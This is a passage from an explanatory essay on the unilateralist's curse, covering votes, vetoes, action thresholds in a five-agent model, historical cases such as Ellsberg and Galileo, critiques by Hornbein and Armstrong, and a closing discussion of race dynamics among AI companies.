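Secrecy makes a wider vote harder. The scientists cannot ask the public whether to publish the altered virus without revealing much of what they want to keep secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the scientists imagine outsiders who know the details, and ask whether those outsiders would want the details released in the real world, where few people know them. This avoids the leak, but the scientists have to guess the outsiders' views, and may assume that outsiders would agree with them.

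There may also be reasons to exclude someone from a vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to accept the result of a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that letting the fifth nation vote may be unfair, since it would influence the others without giving up any freedom of its own, and that excluding it might encourage nations to accept the results of such votes.

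In the five-agent model, excluding the fifth nation from the vote does not change the outcome. If that nation favours the project, that nation will go ahead regardless of the vote. If it is opposed, the project needs the support of three of the other four whether or not the fifth nation votes, provided that a tie among the four counts as a refusal. A project worth −1 goes ahead 17% of the time either way, compared with 3% if all five nations accept the result. The case for excluding the fifth nation therefore rests on fairness and incentives.

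### Whether the norms are moral rules

More than one moral theory can require deference, but its status differs between them. Rule consequentialists think an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected results. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that these rules include a norm of deference, because few people can do the Bayesian calculation. Breaking the norm would then be wrong in itself.

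On many other theories, people have moral reasons to serve the common good, and the norm helps them do so. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz holds that we should normally accept someone's authority if we would act better on our own reasons by following her directives than by judging each case ourselves.

The difference matters when a scientist is sure that a vote has gone wrong. A rule consequentialist who accepts the norm would tell her to comply even if she is right about this paper. If the norm is only an aid, she may set it aside when she has good reason to think it would lead her to the wrong decision. Her own high estimate is not a good enough reason, because the most optimistic person in any group has one. She would need something more, such as evidence the voters had not seen. If she can share that evidence safely,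 she should ask them to vote again.

People who do not follow the norm are also a problem for both views. If one scientist defers while her four colleagues remain naive, the chance that somebody publishes a step worth −1 falls only from 58% to 50%.

### The rules compared

Bostrom and colleagues expect the best norm to be a combination of rules, with each group's choice depending on its existing laws and on how easily its members can communicate. The table below was calculated from their assumptions for five agents and does not appear in their paper. The last column averages over good and bad steps, using the same prior as the threshold calculation, and compares each rule with perfect knowledge of V. A majority vote does nearly as well as pooling every estimate. The action threshold does best among the rules that need no communication, but only if all five agents can calculate and use it.

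| Rule | Acts when V = −1 | Acts when V = +1 | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive agents | 58% | nearly 100% | 53% |
| Imagined vote, knowing only one's own estimate | 58% | nearly 100% | 53% |
| One decider | 16% | 84% | 71% |
| Action threshold of 1.13 | 8% | 95% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 88% |
| Pooled estimate | 1% | 99% | 91% |

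## Vetoes, dissent and the charge of favouring the status quo

The principle of conformity applies equally to people who want to act and people who want to block action, so the charge that it favours the status quo is unfair. It sounds like a rule for keeping things as they are because it discourages people from acting alone.

### Vetoes

Suppose the five scientists can release a vaccine only if all of them agree, and that releasing it is worth +1. With the same errors as before, the chance that at least one wrongly objects is 58%, the same as the chance that at least one wrongly reveals the laboratory secret. Bostrom and colleagues call such cases equivalent to the original curse, "with merely the sign reversed".

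If everyone has a veto, a harmful step worth −1 goes ahead only about once in ten thousand times. But averaged over good and bad steps, using the same prior as before, the group obtains 53% of the best possible value, exactly as it does when anyone can act. The remedy mirrors the one for unilateral action. Each scientist should use her veto only if her estimate is below −1.13, so someone who puts the vaccine at −0.4 should let it through. If all five follow this rule, the chance of losing a vaccine worth +1 falls to 8%.

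The United Nations Security Council also has five members with a veto. In the UN's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new countries out. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. Some of these vetoes served national interests, which the principle does not cover. But governments often appeal to the common good, as the United States did in 2011 when it argued that a resolution condemning Israeli settlements would impede peace talks. A government that sincerely believes its veto serves the common good should ask why no other permanent member saw enough danger to block the resolution. A veto may also fail to prevent the action, because a coalition can sometimes go ahead without the Council's approval.

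Websites that screen posts for dangerous information face a similar choice. If authors decide for themselves, the most optimistic one can publish something harmful, but if each of several reviewers can censor a post, the most nervous one can block something harmless. A majority vote among the reviewers would make both mistakes less likely. Letting readers vote posts down after publication may also teach authors to be more careful, but it cannot make a leaked home address secret again.

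William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, described the same problem in *EA and the current funding situation*, a forum essay from May 2022, and called it the bureaucrat's curse. When people in the movement showed their plans to others and one person objected strongly, going ahead felt irresponsible even when it was right. MacAskill had even seen people use the unilateralist's curse to argue against competition, as if every organisation in the movement should have a monopoly. He advised following the median view rather than the most optimistic or pessimistic one.

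MacAskill also thought the movement was managing the risk of harmful projects fairly well. The movement expected much of its money to come from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. This counts against MacAskill's general optimism, but fraud is a different problem from the unilateralist's curse, and the point about vetoes still holds.

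Nobody seems to have counted whether people cite the principle more often against action than against vetoes, but there are signs of an imbalance. The name "bureaucrat's curse" was new, although Bostrom and colleagues had included vetoes in the original curse. Their examples are mostly about action, and the Security Council appears only in the journal version. MacAskill suggests the imbalance arises because people get public criticism for projects that go wrong but hardly ever for failing to start one.

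People are probably no better at judging when to block than when to act. In Holt and Sherman's experiment, the same error made buyers too bold in one market and too cautious in another. *Cursed Rationalizability* calls the cautious version the "loser's curse".

Some imbalance is justified when only the action is irreversible. The scientists can reconsider keeping a secret, but they can't undo publishing it. But blocking can also do permanent harm, as when people die while a vaccine waits for approval.

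### Galileo, Ellsberg and the historical record

Bostrom and colleagues raise a harder objection themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, so the world might be worse off if everyone had always followed the principle. Their 2013 draft gives the example of Galileo, who under the principle apparently should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. They admit that this is "embarrassing for our argumentation", but add in a footnote that the case may not fit the unilateralist's curse, since it is unclear whether many others could have done what Galileo did, or whether everyone involved wanted only the common good.

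The 2016 version leaves out Galileo and relies on the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those colleagues, he would have expected to lose and would have kept quiet.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. This is plausible, but they also suggest that the successes may be better remembered because they were rarer and more extreme, which partly undermines their reply. If one success in ten does more good than the nine failures do harm, the mavericks have still made the world better. To settle the matter, researchers would need to list unilateral acts without knowing the results, then estimate how much good or harm each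 did.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg, because many people outside the government would have wanted to read the papers. But almost anyone can imagine a public that agrees with them. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, figured out how the hydrogen bomb works and published an explanation. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and all had kept it secret. The magazine argued that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and it too could have claimed that outsiders were on its side. A wider electorate restrains people only if they choose it before they know which side it would favour.

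A better defence of Ellsberg starts from a comment on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, which points out that most of the people who chose not to leak the papers had taken part in the conduct the papers revealed. A leaker also risked prison. The officials' silence was therefore poor evidence of what they thought would be good for the country, so Ellsberg had much less reason to defer to it than a scientist has to defer to four disinterested colleagues.

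Another reply in the 2013 draft is that the mavericks may have been lucky, as a gambler can win after betting irrationally. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection that luck cannot explain centuries of good results by arguing that the bets were connected. If science and innovation turned out well in general, many separate acts of defiance would have succeeded together, as if everyone had made one large bet.

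This reply could explain away almost any historical record. A long run of good results should also change what people expect from the next step. Suppose that, judging by the record, steps of a certain kind are worth +1 on average, rather than the zero assumed in the earlier calculation. A lone scientist should then act whenever her own estimate is above −1, because the good record outweighs mild pessimism. In a group of five who cannot communicate, each should still act only if her estimate is above about 0.7, compared with 1.13 before. A good record is therefore a reason to act more often, but the threshold remains much higher for a member of the group than for a lone scientist.

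### Whether the curse is mostly good

The most important reply concerns other pressures to conform. If scholars in the past deferred too much to authority, the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action, in which case lifting it would have done harm. In the 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues compare lifting the curse alone to putting a new boot on the left foot while keeping an old moccasin on the right.

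The five-agent model shows how large the harm could be. Suppose fear of punishment already stops each scientist from acting unless her estimate is above 1.13. The group then already behaves, by accident, as the principle recommends, and it takes a step worth +1 about 95% of the time. If the scientists then learn about the curse and each raises her threshold by another 1.13, the figure falls to 42%.

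In April 2020 David Hornbein argued in *The Unilateralist’s Curse Is Mostly Good* that the pressures to conform are as strong as ever. People go along with a group even when it is plainly wrong, as the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments found, and they are loyal to friends and tribes. Societies punish dissenters, sometimes by imprisoning them but more often by withholding money and promotion. Hornbein's main concern is that better ways of doing things are hard to find, so discouraging people from trying slows progress. He thinks the dangers of fields such as weapons technology are already widely understood, and that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a small part of the problem. He concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm.

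The model partly supports Hornbein. When good and bad steps are equally likely, letting anyone act does exactly as well as letting anyone veto. If steps are good on average, letting anyone act does better. So if conformity means waiting until nobody objects, Hornbein is right to prefer the curse in any field where most new ideas are good. But a majority vote does better than either rule even when the average step is worth +1 and about 84% of steps are good.

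Hornbein's examples are less convincing. Two of them are Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Their opponents were not well-meaning colleagues with a different estimate of the common good. Another is Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, which any hospital could try and then abandon. These cases show that disobedience can be admirable, but they are little help in deciding whether to reveal a laboratory secret. The horsepox case also weakens his claim that people already understand the dangers in sensitive fields, because experts still disagree about whether publishing that work was harmful.

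Bostrom and colleagues suspect that science, at least, has changed since Galileo's time. Scientists now win prizes for being original and being first, so the bias against independent action may be weak or gone. Esvelt's complaint that researchers hide their plans from competitors supports this. Hornbein is probably right about a junior official who fears for her job, while Bostrom and colleagues are probably right about a laboratory racing to publish. Even where pressure to conform is strong, it is a crude substitute for the principle of conformity, because it discourages any action that offends powerful people, harmless or not.

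Some commenters on Hornbein's post argued that technology has made the historical record a poor guide. If one inventor had not built the machine gun, another would have built it slightly later, but a future invention might end human history, or end the period in which such dangers exist. A sceptic answered that people in every age could have said the same, and that gunpowder, new trade routes and other upheavals had not produced a disaster for humanity as a whole. That is weak reassurance, because people can look back only on disasters that humanity survived.

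Another commenter argued that the famous cases fall outside the principle because it assumes that everyone wants the common good. On this view, the Church did not share Galileo's values, and the officials around Ellsberg had their own conduct to hide. This makes the cases much weaker objections to the principle, but it also means the principle covers fewer real disputes. The same commenter thought the principle suits effective altruists unusually well, because similar ideas of the common good drew them together.

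### Keeping disagreement alive

Votes and pooled estimates work because people make different mistakes. If two of the five scientists adopt a third's opinion, those three always form a majority, and the vote is no more accurate than one person's judgement. The chance of approving a step worth −1 rises from 3% to 16%. If the group averages its five estimates instead, the chance rises from 1% to about 7%.

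A commenter on Hornbein's post complains that people who worry about the curse want to suppress the independent thinking a group needs to correct itself. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to the slogan Bostrom and colleagues use for moral deference. This advice may be hard to follow, since someone whose dissent never leads to anything may stop trying to form her own view. MacAskill worried that people in effective altruism, including its grantmakers, deferred too much to anyone with a reputation for being clever. One of his remedies was to have many independent sources of funding, so that someone with an unusual idea would not depend on one donor's opinion.

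People can also spoil a vote by being cautious twice. The threshold of 1.13 allows for colleagues' silence, but a vote already includes their opinions. If all five kept that threshold when voting, they would approve a step worth +1 40% of the time, compared with 97% if each voted on her uncorrected estimate. A group should therefore agree on one remedy and ask members for their uncorrected estimates.

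### Helping the wrong groups

The 2013 draft raises another objection, which the journal version leaves out. The principle could help harmful groups hold together. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them can destroy by leaving. Leaving is a form of spoiling, so the principle would discourage it. The cartel would be more likely to survive, and everyone else would be worse off.

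Mafia bosses do not serve the common good, so strictly speaking the principle does not apply to them. But they may believe they do, and so might follow the principle in good faith. The same danger exists in other groups. The 2013 draft discusses Ellsberg as an example, because only the officials who knew the secret could reveal it, while many of those with most to gain from the leak were members of the public. An official who consults only other officials will tend to protect the institution they all work for.

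Bostrom and colleagues again suggest counting a wider group of people. This helps if the official asks what those outside the institution would want, but a group that deceives itself about the common good is likely to misjudge outsiders' wishes too. The objection applies to anything that makes cooperation easier, including honest communication, so it is a reason to look at what a group does before helping it coordinate.

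### Where institutions already do the work

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but doubts that people need to apply it everywhere. A single city could probably afford to start cooling the planet, but it is hard to imagine one doing so while the rest of the world objects. Countries already negotiate about pollution, slowly and tediously, until every powerful country at least grudgingly accepts the result. In those talks they also have to share information and estimates. Armstrong does not discuss a drawback of this process, which is that requiring every powerful country to accept an agreement gives each of them something close to a veto.

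In other cases, later checks make early caution unnecessary. Armstrong describes a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug and flags possible side effects. She should pass the drug on, because the many later stages of testing exist largely to find such problems. Markets work in a similar way. Most new businesses fail, so an entrepreneur has good reason to doubt her own optimism, but society benefits when many people try.

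Armstrong sees three areas in which the curse still matters. The first is the small chance of an extreme disaster, which institutions handle badly because they have little experience of it. Researchers who altered flu viruses defended their work with internal reviews and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge, which suit ordinary research but not work that could release a dangerous virus. With little evidence, people also rely on different theoretical models, so their estimates vary more and the curse grows worse. The second area is weak regulation, as in the 1920s, when governments could not effectively stop companies from adding lead to petrol. The third is new technology, especially when a large company can give it to huge numbers of people before any regulator responds. Armstrong thought that AI would belong to all three areas in the future, though it did not yet in 2016.

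By 2025 people were debating whether AI companies faced a problem of this kind. Sharpe (2025) argued in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the companies were caught in a race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most capable humans at almost everything. Sharpe wrote that everyone might privately think it mad to build AGI without strong guarantees of safety, but nobody wanted to be the one urging caution while others surged ahead.

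Matthew Barnett replied that this misdescribes the companies' incentives. If AI caused human extinction, its builders would die too, and if it brought wealth and medical progress, the benefits would reach far beyond one company. On this view, the companies move at different speeds mainly because they disagree about how large the risks and benefits are.

Barnett offered the companies' differing estimates as a reason to doubt that there was a coordination problem, but such differences produce the unilateralist's curse. If each company acts on its own judgement, the least worried one sets the pace. Barnett answered in the same discussion that this is harmful only if building AI is bad on balance, and that regulators with a veto could block something good. Both points follow from the model, but they don't settle whether AI development is good or bad on balance, which is what the two sides disagree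 about.

The model also fits AI companies imperfectly because Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of a step does not depend on who takes it, while many people in AI believe that it matters greatly who builds the most powerful systems. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race between competitors who hold this belief. In the basic version, the severity of a catastrophe does not affect a competitor's choice, because the competitor would suffer the same harm whether it led or followed. If each competitor also thinks that its rivals are more careless than itself, those who fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to race.

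The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, but in the original model fear of harm makes agents hold back, while in the race it makes them act. A company that is merely too optimistic could correct its estimate by taking its rivals' doubts seriously, but one racing out of fear already shares those doubts and would need some assurance that its rivals will slow down too.
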